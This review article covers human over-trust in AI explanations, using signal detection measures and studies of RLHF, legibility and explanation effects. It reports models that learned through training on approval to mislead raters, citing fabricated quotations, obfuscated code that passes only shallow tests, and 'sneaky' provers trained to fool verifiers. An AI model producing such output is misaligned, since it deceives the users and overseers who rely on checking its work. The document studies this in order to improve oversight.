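# How persuasive but wrong AI explanations mislead human evaluators

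## What raters are asked to judge and how over-trust is measured

Over-trust in an AI system means accepting a wrong answer that one should have rejected or left undecided. Concern about it has grown with large language models (LLMs), which answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose and usually supply supporting text with their answers. If an answer is wrong but the supporting text is persuasive, the person judging it may accept an answer they would have doubted on its own. Researchers study over-trust by showing people answers that the researchers know to be right or wrong, with and without explanations, and counting how many of each people accept.

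A rater is anyone who judges an AI output, whether a paid annotator, a study participant or an ordinary user. AI companies pay annotators to label and compare outputs, and these judgments become training data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. If raters approve persuasive wrong answers, RLHF trains the model to produce more of them. Developers and researchers also rely on raters to evaluate finished systems, particularly on questions with no answer key. In everyday use, the rater is the student, doctor or lawyer deciding whether to act on an output. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) describe having the system recommend and a human accept or reject as the dominant arrangement for using predictive AI alongside experts. They note that the European AI Act explicitly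 calls for human oversight in high-stakes applications.

Oversight of this kind is easy when raters can solve the problem themselves, because they can compare their answer with the AI's and hardly need the explanation. It is much harder when they cannot solve it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) set out to reproduce this harder situation by recruiting high-school graduates to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Most of them could not solve the problems but knew enough to follow an explanation, whereas people with no background in the subject would have found every explanation equally opaque.

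*Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018) lists what people consider when judging a claim: whether it fits what they already know, whether it is consistent and plausible, whether evidence supports it, whether other people accept it, and whether its source is credible. People can assess each of these by working through the details, which takes effort, or by relying on how easy the claim is to process. A rater who lacks the relevant knowledge has little to compare the claim with. The evidence comes from the same system as the answer, and often there is nobody else to ask. The rater is left to judge how plausible the text seems, and a wrong solution can seem quite plausible.

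### Final answers and the text around them

The final answer is the conclusion an output gives, such as a number, a multiple-choice option, or a verdict. An explanation is any accompanying text meant to support that answer. Explanations differ in when and how they are produced, which affects what a rater can learn from them.

A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model produces before its final answer. Models generate it because it improves their answers, and it may run to many pages of attempts and corrections. A reasoning summary is a shortened version of the trace that the user sees instead. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all show users what seem to be summaries and withhold the raw traces. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer and justifies it. A different model can write it, as in the exam-problem study, where DeepSeek R1 solved the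 problems and DeepSeek V3 wrote the justifications. Most post-hoc explanations argue only for the answer, but a two-sided explanation argues both for and against it.

None of these texts is a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince readers and present a valid path to the solution, from faithful ones, which reflect the process that produced the output. The studies it reviews found reasoning traces that left out factors that had influenced the answer, and models that gave accurate answers after irrelevant reasoning text. An explanation's faithfulness also doesn't settle whether the answer is correct, since a faithful explanation can record a mistake and a correct answer can come with an unfaithful one. A rater's practical concern is whether reading the text makes it easier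 to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Trust, agreement, reliance and detection

Studies of over-trust measure several different things, which are often all called trust. Self-reported trust is how much raters say they trust the system, usually on a numerical scale. Agreement is whether they endorse a particular final answer. Reliance is whether they adopt the AI's answer as their own or act on it. Error detection is whether they notice a fault in the answer or in the reasoning behind it.

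Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, collected three of these measures from the same 800 participants. Each participant saw one image with a short social scenario, a model's verdict on whether the conduct in it was acceptable, and a chain of reasoning, into which the researchers had in many cases inserted an error. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments. Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (+0.82), while error detection correlated negatively with both agreement (−0.29) and trust (−0.45). The researchers take this as a sign that reported trust mostly follows agreement with the verdict. A reader who has spotted an error has good reason to trust the system less, so the negative correlations alone do not prove carelessness. But they are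 weak enough that a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for a test of whether people catch errors.

These measures can differ for ordinary reasons. A rater may agree with an answer because she already held that opinion, without the AI having influenced her. To establish reliance, an experimenter needs a comparison, such as the rater's own answer before seeing the AI's. A rater may also distrust the system in general but accept its answer because she has no better one. And a flaw in the reasoning does not show that the conclusion is wrong, because flawed reasoning sometimes leads to a correct result.

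People can also rely on AI too little. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting deepfakes. People whose initial judgment was wrong switched to the AI's correct answer in only 34% of cases, while those whose initial judgment was right kept it in 80% of cases when the AI wrongly disagreed. Raters of hard exam problems often have no initial judgment to compare with the AI's, so this result isn't evidence that they would be equally reluctant to accept its answer.

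### Counting accepted and rejected answers

If the experimenter knows which answers are correct, and raters must accept or reject each one, every judgment falls into one of four cells.

| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | Hit | Miss |
| **Answer is wrong** | False positive | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of correct answers that raters accept, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that they accept. Over-trust raises the false-positive rate, but that rate should be read alongside the hit rate, because a rater who rejects every answer has a rate of zero on both.

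The false-discovery rate has a different denominator. It is the share of accepted answers that are wrong (false positives divided by hits plus false positives). It therefore depends on how often the AI errs as well as on how well the user judges. The measure that Palod and colleagues call "false trust" is a false-discovery rate. They deliberately made half of the AI's answers wrong, so their percentages do not apply to a system that is usually right.

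Signal detection theory separates a rater's skill from their general willingness to say "correct". Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) set out the model and its formulas in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. When the model is applied to AI answers, each answer gives the rater a stronger or weaker impression of correctness. Correct answers give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from correct and wrong answers overlap. The rater sets a threshold and accepts every answer whose impression exceeds it. Lowering the threshold lets in more correct answers but also more wrong ones. The only way to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones is to reduce the overlap.

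Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impression left by correct answers and that left by wrong ones, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the rater cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones, and higher values mean better discrimination. Response bias, written c, gives the position of the threshold relative to the neutral point midway between the two averages:

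c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false-positive rate)) / 2

A negative c indicates a leaning towards "correct", whatever the truth, and a positive c a leaning towards "wrong". (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the reading.)

To see why the separation matters, suppose raters judge 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, first with no explanation and then with a persuasive one. The explanation raises both acceptance rates by half a unit on the z scale.

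| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, of 100 | 69 | 84 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 100 | 31 | 50 |
| All answers accepted, of 200 | 100 | 134 |
| Judgments that are right | 69% | 67% |
| False-discovery rate | 31% | 37% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Response bias, c | 0.00 | −0.50 |

With the explanation, raters accept a third more answers. They accept 84 of the correct answers, up from 69, but also 19 more of the wrong ones. Their d′ is unchanged, which means they are more willing to say "right" but no better at telling right from wrong. A researcher who looked only at agreement would find that the explanation had increased trust, and one who looked only at the correct answers would find that raters recognised more of them, but neither would see that the raters' ability to tell right from wrong had stayed the same.

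Many studies report accuracy, the share of judgments that are right, but it does not reliably measure a shift in raters' willingness to accept answers, because the same shift can lower or raise accuracy depending on where the raters started. In the table, accuracy falls by two points. Suppose a more cautious group, also with a d′ of 0.99, accepts 50 correct answers and 16 wrong ones, and an explanation shifts them by the same half unit, to 69 and 31. Their accuracy rises from 67% to 69%.

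The false-discovery rate also depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI were right nine times in ten, the raters who see the explanation would accept 756 of 900 correct answers and 50 of 100 wrong ones. Only 6% of the answers they accepted would be wrong, compared with 37% in the table, even though they would be just as likely to accept any given wrong answer.

Researchers on AI assistance have begun to adopt these measures. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection to catching inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures, accuracy and reliance, can miss a change in how much evidence people demand before they say yes. In Berger and colleagues' data, if adopting correct contrary advice counts as a hit (34%) and adopting wrong contrary advice as a false positive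 (20%), d′ is about 0.4 and c is about +0.6. These values indicate weak discrimination and a strong leaning towards refusing the advice, which agrees with the diagnosis Berger and colleagues reach with their own signal detection model. The choice of measure can also change what a study appears to show. When recalculated as d′, the exam-problem results are more favourable to reasoning traces than the researchers' own summary of them.

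According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d′ is independent of response bias only if raters' impressions of correct answers and of wrong answers both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. They find the assumption of equal spread particularly doubtful. A plain accept-or-reject task can't test it, but a task in which raters grade their certainty can, because each step on the scale acts as a separate threshold with its own hit and false-positive rates. A rater who accepts all of the correct answers has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite, and this happens often when each person judges only a few items. One common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false positives, and 1 to the number of correct answers and to the number of wrong answers, before dividing. Another is to pool the judgments of several raters, which makes sense only if they have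 similar skill and thresholds.

Graded certainty can also be used to measure calibration, which is the agreement between how confident people are and how often they are right. Sensitive raters are not necessarily well calibrated. Conversely, a rater who is right 55% of the time and claims 55% confidence is well calibrated but nearly useless as a check on the AI.

### Why readable text feels true

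The leading psychological account of why persuasive text shifts judgment is that people treat processing fluency, or how easy information feels to take in, as a sign of truth. The original demonstration varied the colour of the text rather than its argument or style. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in colours that stood out well, such as dark blue or red, and others in colours that were harder to read, such as yellow. Participants judged the highly visible statements true significantly more often than chance, and the moderately visible ones true at chance level.

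This effect has not held up well. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies in which participants read high-contrast statements faster, but colour contrast made no difference to their judgments of truth. Their meta-analysis, which combines these results with published ones, suggests that the effect is less robust than psychologists had thought. The evidence is much stronger for repetition, which also makes statements easier to process. People rate statements they have encountered before as truer than new ones.

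It remains unclear whether such an effect lowers sensitivity or only shifts response bias. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (Schmidt and Heck, 2026) compares two models of how people combine knowledge with fluency. In the first, people rely on fluency only when they don't know the answer. The gap between hit rate and false-positive rate then equals K, the probability of knowing the answer, and repetition does not change it. In the second, people rely on fluency first, with probability F, and use their knowledge only in the remaining cases, so the gap shrinks to (1 − F) × K. With K at 0.4 and F at 0.5, the gap falls from 40 percentage points to 20. Three experiments favoured the second model, but a pure response bias remains possible if people know different amounts about true and false statements.

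For a rater who knows nothing about the answer, K is zero and the two models coincide. Fluency raises acceptance of everything, and the rater has no discrimination to lose. The models also measure discrimination differently from d′. In the invented example, the gap between the two rates falls from 38 points to 34, which is a small loss of discrimination under these models but no change in d′. Small differences in sensitivity between two kinds of explanation therefore call for some caution, since they may depend on the model used to calculate them.

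Evidence on the fluency of AI text is thinner. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people assess chatbot answers over three rounds, evaluators recognised errors less often as the answers became more plausible and fluent. But the more plausible answers may have contained subtler errors, which would produce the same pattern. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) reports that users who had no signals about a text's origin rated fluent false text at 6.28 on average and true text at 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .43). This result is weak evidence that no difference exists, and comparing false text with true text cannot by itself show how much fluency contributed to the ratings.

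## Models trained on human approval become harder to check

In RLHF, raters' own judgments shape the text, so their approval of persuasive wrong answers can make such answers more common. In the fluency experiments, by contrast, the researchers decided how the text looked and how often people saw it.

A little arithmetic shows when to expect this. Suppose a model is right in a share p of cases, and raters accept a share H of its correct answers (the hit rate) and a share F of its wrong ones (the false-positive rate). The share of all its answers that they approve is then:

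approval = p × H + (1 − p) × F

Approval rises when a model is right more often, but also when its wrong answers become more convincing. If the model is right half the time (p = 0.5) and raters approve 65% of its correct answers (H = 0.65) and 45% of its wrong ones (F = 0.45), overall approval is 55%. Raising the model's accuracy to 60% adds 2 percentage points, while making its wrong answers as acceptable as its correct ones adds 10. The gain from accuracy depends on H − F, which measures how well raters tell right from wrong. If they couldn't tell the two apart, greater accuracy would not raise approval.

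This can happen without any developer intending it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies similar reasoning to models' tendency to affirm what a user already believes. It argues that if people prefer replies that match their premises, a model of those preferences can learn to score agreement highly, and training on its scores then amplifies agreement with false premises.

### Wen and colleagues' experiment

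*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this argument with human raters. Developers rarely train on human judgments directly, because collecting one for every output would cost too much. They instead use an automatic score that imitates those judgments, usually from a second model called a reward model. The model being trained can learn to exploit quirks in this score that no person shares. One earlier summarisation model, for example, learned to earn high automatic scores with barely readable summaries. People notice such failures quickly, but Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether training also produces errors that people miss.

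They used two tasks with known answers. QuALITY consists of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The researchers cut the four answer options to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and had the model pick one and argue for it. APPS consists of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test. The reading model was a version of Llama 2 and the programming model was a version of DeepSeek-Coder. Each has 7 billion parameters, and both are small and old by 2026 standards.

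The researchers trained the reading model in two separate runs, one with a task-specific reward model trained on people's untimed judgments of arguments for QuALITY answers, and one with a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies and choose the better one. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This rule was modeled on raters in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. It correlated with raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as closely as those verdicts did with each other (0.63), and more closely than true correctness did (0.49).

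Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork to judge the reading questions, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The researchers had dropped ten candidates from each group after a training phase, including people who blindly agreed with the model's arguments. Reading raters had three minutes with the passage, the question and the model's answer and argument. Programming raters had ten minutes and could run their own tests. All raters gave their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as acceptance. Raters earned more for correct judgments, did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and never saw the same question twice.

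| Task and reward | Change in approval, points | Raters' error rate, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false-positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 on APPS, which the abstract writes as 24.1% and 18.3%. The QuALITY figure comes from the task-specific reward. In relative terms, raters accepted wrong outputs about 60% more often in both cases.

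True accuracy barely improved in any of the three runs, so the higher approval did not come from better answers. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later examination of the study's code by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that accuracy fell from about 52% to about 50% with the general reward. That is no better than guessing on a question with two options.

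Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each reading question had just two options, so the model gave the same wrong answer both times and only its argument changed. The reading task is therefore a fairly direct test of how a post-hoc explanation affects evaluators.

The error rates suggest that raters became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as readier to accept any answer. When half the answers are correct, the gap between the hit rate and the false-positive rate equals 1 minus twice the error rate. By this rough estimate, the gap for the general reward fell from about 18 points before training to about 4 after it. Greater readiness to accept answers would also have raised the false-positive rate, but on its own it would have narrowed the gap by only a few points. With the task-specific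 reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance. Some of these errors were correct answers about which the rater was unsure, since 50% confidence counted as rejection.

Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reading reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few easily misled people don't account for the effect. The programming result has the weakest statistical support (p = 0.049), as expected with ten raters.

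The effect of the time limit is harder to assess. Reading raters used their full three minutes both before and after training, which is too short to read 5,000 tokens closely. They had to search the passage for support, and the trained model's quotations made the search seem unnecessary. Programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Because the limit was the same before and after training, it cannot by itself explain why the error rates rose. But the study didn't test a longer limit, so the increase might shrink or disappear if raters had time to check properly. Wen and colleagues suggest testing more and less capable raters.

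### How the wrong outputs changed

Before training, the reading model often gave poor arguments for its wrong answers. Some began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other, or cited evidence unrelated to the model's choice. After training, its arguments were more consistent and their fallacies subtler. They still included made-up evidence, but raters found it more convincing.

One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. The untrained model chose the wrong option, that publishers would have more money, and defended it with general remarks about publishing costs. The trained model chose the same option but presented what looked like quotations from the passage, with named researchers and estimates of the economic benefit in billions of dollars. Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated. The rater accepted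 the answer, citing the statistics. But even real estimates of the benefit to a national economy would not show that publishers gain money.

The programs came without any supporting text, so raters had to judge the code itself. In one case, the untrained model had put the central check in a separate, clearly named function, where raters could easily find the mistake. The trained model used nested loops and conditions instead of a separate function. Raters couldn't follow the code, so they wrote tests, and the program passed them all. But it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. Across the wrong programs, the trained model used fewer helper functions and more complex control flow. It also made fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

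The arguments therefore became easier to follow, while the code became harder to read. In both tasks, the outputs passed whatever check raters had time for, which was looking for supporting evidence in the arguments and running a few tests on the code. This limits how far processing fluency can explain the results, since raters accepted more of the wrong programs even though the code was harder to read.

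Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors automatically with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In earlier research, a probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. On Wen and colleagues' own model, the method did little better than chance. A method that detects deliberately planted deception may therefore miss errors that training has made convincing by accident.

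### What the reward model could see

Wen and colleagues presented their set-up as standard RLHF. Chandna and colleagues dispute this after inspecting the code and rerunning part of the training. They mainly object that the reward models for the reading task received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage. The reward models therefore could not check an answer or a quotation against the text and could only score how good the argument looked.

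The model received little more during training. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, although Llama 2 can process 4,096. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it classified about 86 to 88% as lacking enough information to answer the question. They also found that each trained model gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers. Before RLHF, the model already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

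The shortened passages kept p in the approval formula near 0.5, and a reward model without the passage could hardly favour correct answers, so convincing arguments were almost the only way to earn more reward. This made the setting very favourable to the effect the study tested for.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the set-up for the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy now rose during training from 49% to 72%. They conclude that the missing information had caused the original failure, which they define as accuracy falling while the reward rises. But when they kept the newer model and the new prompts and cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell while the reward rose. The change of model or prompts must therefore account for part of the difference. The arguments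 could still have become more persuasive even though accuracy stayed near chance. Testing that would require human raters, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study.

Chandna and colleagues report that the original researchers called the flaws in the reward models an intrinsic part of the design, because realistic human evaluation involves limited information and shortened text. The first author also replied that human judges in earlier work on QuALITY had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper never mentions these choices, and that the earlier judges had other help, including a tool that marked whether each quotation appeared in the text.

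Real raters often cannot check an answer, as with the hard exam problems described earlier, and a reward model trained on their judgments will miss some of the same errors. But the raters in this study could read the passage, however briefly, while the reward model was not given it at all. The study shows that a reward that cannot detect truth can produce arguments that mislead people. It is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does so, and the effect on the reading task is probably inflated. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

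Their objections apply less strongly to the programming result. They found that the experiment's code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, a limit that may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. They call this less extreme than the problem with the reading task, and they did not retrain the programming model. The programming reward was also a reasonable imitation of what raters did. The programming result is therefore the better evidence that training on a human-like check produces errors that pass that check, though the study used only ten raters for this task.

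A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found a similar pattern on other benchmarks when it compared the text that models produced before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of responses received the highest satisfaction rating, which the study reports as a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language that the study tracks became markedly more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. On a second benchmark, about political neutrality, the increases ranged from about 4% to 10%. These measures do not show how many false claims a rater would have accepted.

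### Rewarding correct answers instead

When an answer key exists, developers can reward correctness instead of approval. For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained the same kinds of model this way and tested them on 160 of their 250 questions. Accuracy rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false-positive rate increased much less than under the human-like rewards, which supports their claim that the reward was responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself. If this run used the same shortened passages, the rise in accuracy is also relevant to the criticism, because it shows that the reading model had some room to improve even with them.

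The explanations did not improve along with the answers. This reward did not depend on the quality of the reading model's arguments, and raters found them unconvincing and often chose "unsure". That is safer than accepting an answer they cannot check, but it means the arguments did not help raters recognise correct answers either. In programming, where the tests checked the output directly, raters became more confident and better calibrated.

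In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a model to solve grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each one in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

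The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each of a set of solutions from different stages of training. Raters had to decide whether the whole solution was correct, not just its final answer. They could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the starting model had written them, but they were slower and made more mistakes with the trained model's solutions. Their performance declined most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, which is where checking matters most.

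Training can therefore make outputs harder to check in two ways. Rewarding approval can make errors look right, so that raters accept them, while rewarding only correct answers can produce text that raters cannot follow. Raters are less likely to over-trust text they cannot follow, but they also cannot catch the errors that remain in it.

### Training for checkability

Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep the gain in accuracy without losing readable solutions. They trained the model, which they call the prover, against a much weaker model, the verifier, that had to check its work. In the main version, the verifier took about a thousandth as much computation to train as the prover.

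They wanted the pair to be complete and sound. Completeness means that the prover always produces correct solutions that the verifier accepts. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even those written to fool it by a prover of the same kind. No real model fully achieves either, so the researchers looked for an accurate prover and a verifier that accepted most of its correct solutions and few incorrect ones from a limited set of attacks.

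Each round of training began by teaching the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of both. The prover was then instructed to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It earned reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when helpful and with incorrect ones when sneaky. The sneaky solutions were added to the verifier's training data for the next round, so it kept learning from errors that had fooled earlier versions. The training setup that worked best gave a fixed penalty to any solution the verifier scored below average.

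In the main human study, 75 raters made nearly 16,000 judgments, again with 45 seconds for each solution. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as its training progressed. By the end, they judged its solutions as well as they had judged the starting model's, even though the prover now solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

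The incorrect solutions in that study were a cooperative model's accidental mistakes. Raters did less well with the sneaky prover, whose errors were designed to persuade. As training went on, its mistakes became more localised and harder to spot, and raters judged its solutions less accurately. The abstract reports this decline without qualification, but the decline comes from a pilot study with ten raters and a one-minute limit. The raters saw the rounds in order over about a month, and the researchers say that learning or fatigue may have affected the data. Fatigue could have produced the decline, although learning would tend to hide one. The pilot is therefore weak evidence, but like the programming result, it suggests that errors which fool an automatic check can also fool people.

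In another run, closer to how RLHF normally works, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, not for being correct. The verifier took the place of the human rater. Each round continued until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right. When the researchers retrained the verifier on the solutions that had fooled it, the prover's accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds. Verifiers of up to about a hundredth of the prover's size eventually prevented the collapse for as long as training continued, and larger ones needed fewer rounds to do so. But human raters in the flawed pilot judged solutions from later rounds no more accurately than those from earlier ones.

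Training for checkability also has practical limits. It needs problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues tested it on only one set of fairly easy problems, which most adults could solve with more time. Training was unstable when the verifier was one ten-thousandth the size of the prover, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. In both cases the solutions were hard to read.

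They suggested that the legibility tax might arise because one text had to both work out the answer and explain it to a reader. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) gives these tasks to separate models. One model solves the problem and stays unchanged, while a second, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check. This made solutions more legible without reducing accuracy, but the improvement is qualitative, and measuring it with human raters is left to future work. A rater who sees only the translation also has to rely on the translator to preserve the solver's mistakes. The training aims for faithful translations, but whether people can spot mistakes in them remains untested.

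## Adding explanations, length and sources to an answer

Every rater in Wen and colleagues' reading task saw an argument along with the answer, so the experiment shows that some arguments mislead more than others, but not how people would have judged the answers alone. Several research groups have compared judgments of answers with and without explanations, and some have also varied the explanation's length, how sure it sounds, and whether links or documents come with it.

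### Answers with and without an explanation

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) began with a study of 16 people who thought aloud while answering three questions each with ChatGPT's help. The questions had definite answers, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. In the 13 cases where it was wrong, they still agreed with it nine times, with an average confidence of 6.15 on a seven-point scale. Participants then tried follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. Confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases and fell in eight, but only three answers changed. The sample is too small for firm conclusions, and the researchers used it mainly to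 decide what to test next. Participants had mentioned explanations, contradictions and sources as reasons for relying on ChatGPT or doubting it.

The researchers preregistered the main experiment, which had 308 participants. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question they saw one reply from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and a reply could include an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Each participant saw all eight combinations of correctness, explanation and sources once and received no feedback. ChatGPT wrote the explanations post hoc, after the researchers told it which answer to justify, and each was a single paragraph of at most 180 words. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and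 led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, even when Theta's answer was wrong.

| Theta's reply | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

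The last two columns apply the signal detection formulas to the pooled percentages. Without sources, an explanation raised agreement with correct answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by almost 5. Most of this increase is a shift in response bias. The small rise in d′ may be due to chance, since Kim and colleagues report no significant interaction between explanations and answer correctness in their analysis of agreement.

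The negative d′ in the first row means that people agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones. This is because the researchers wanted questions that people could not answer from memory, and kept the 12 that fewer than half of a pilot group had got right. On such questions, the wrong answer usually sounds more likely. The rate of agreement with wrong answers, around 80%, is therefore not typical, and the differences between the rows are more informative than the rates themselves.

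Judging by participants' ratings, the explanations did little to help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. When Theta gave no sources, adding an explanation raised the rating of its justification from 2.6 to 5.5 out of 7 for correct answers and from 2.8 to 5.5 for wrong ones. It also made participants more confident in their own final answers and cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71% to 28% when Theta was right and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong.

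### When an explanation contradicts itself

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One supported Theta's claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Another stated that skin has a higher percentage of water than lungs, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third supported the claim that all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, but listed the echidna as another exception.

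Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent and about 73% when there was none. A contradiction can help because a rater can see from the text alone, without knowing the subject, that at least one statement is false. In these three cases the supporting facts pointed to the right answer, so a careful reader could also correct the mistake. In the think-aloud study, contradictions led people to investigate. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, checked the details over three more rounds of questions, and reached the correct answer.

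The evidence for this effect is limited. Kim and colleagues did not insert the contradictions themselves, so the lower agreement could come from something else about those three questions, such as a less tempting wrong answer. No explanation for a correct answer contradicted itself, so we don't know whether contradictions would also make people reject correct answers. Seven in ten participants still agreed with an answer that its own explanation refuted. Training on approval may also make contradictions rarer, since the model's arguments for wrong answers became more consistent after RLHF in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

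### Longer explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studies whether explanations convey how likely a model is to be right. When a model picks an answer, it assigns that answer a probability, which the researchers call model confidence. Users normally don't see this number and have to judge from the text. The researchers compare model confidence with people's confidence in the model in two ways. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely each matches the model's accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates correct answers from wrong ones.

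To measure calibration, the researchers sorted confidence ratings into bins of equal width and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |average confidence − accuracy|

The sum runs over the bins, n is the number of ratings in a bin and N is the total number of ratings. An ECE of 0 means that, for example, answers rated 70% likely to be right are right 70% of the time. They measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

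In the first experiment, 122 people each read a model's default explanations for 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The models' confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, while people's confidence did so with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60. If the normal model behind d′ holds, an AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3, and 0.75 to about 0.95. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained information about correctness that the explanations did not convey.

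People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions doesn't seem to fully explain this. The researchers picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence and so included many that were hard for the models, which lowered the small GPT-4o's accuracy from 85% to 63%. But PaLM 2's accuracy hardly changed (51% to 50%), and people's calibration was worst for PaLM 2.

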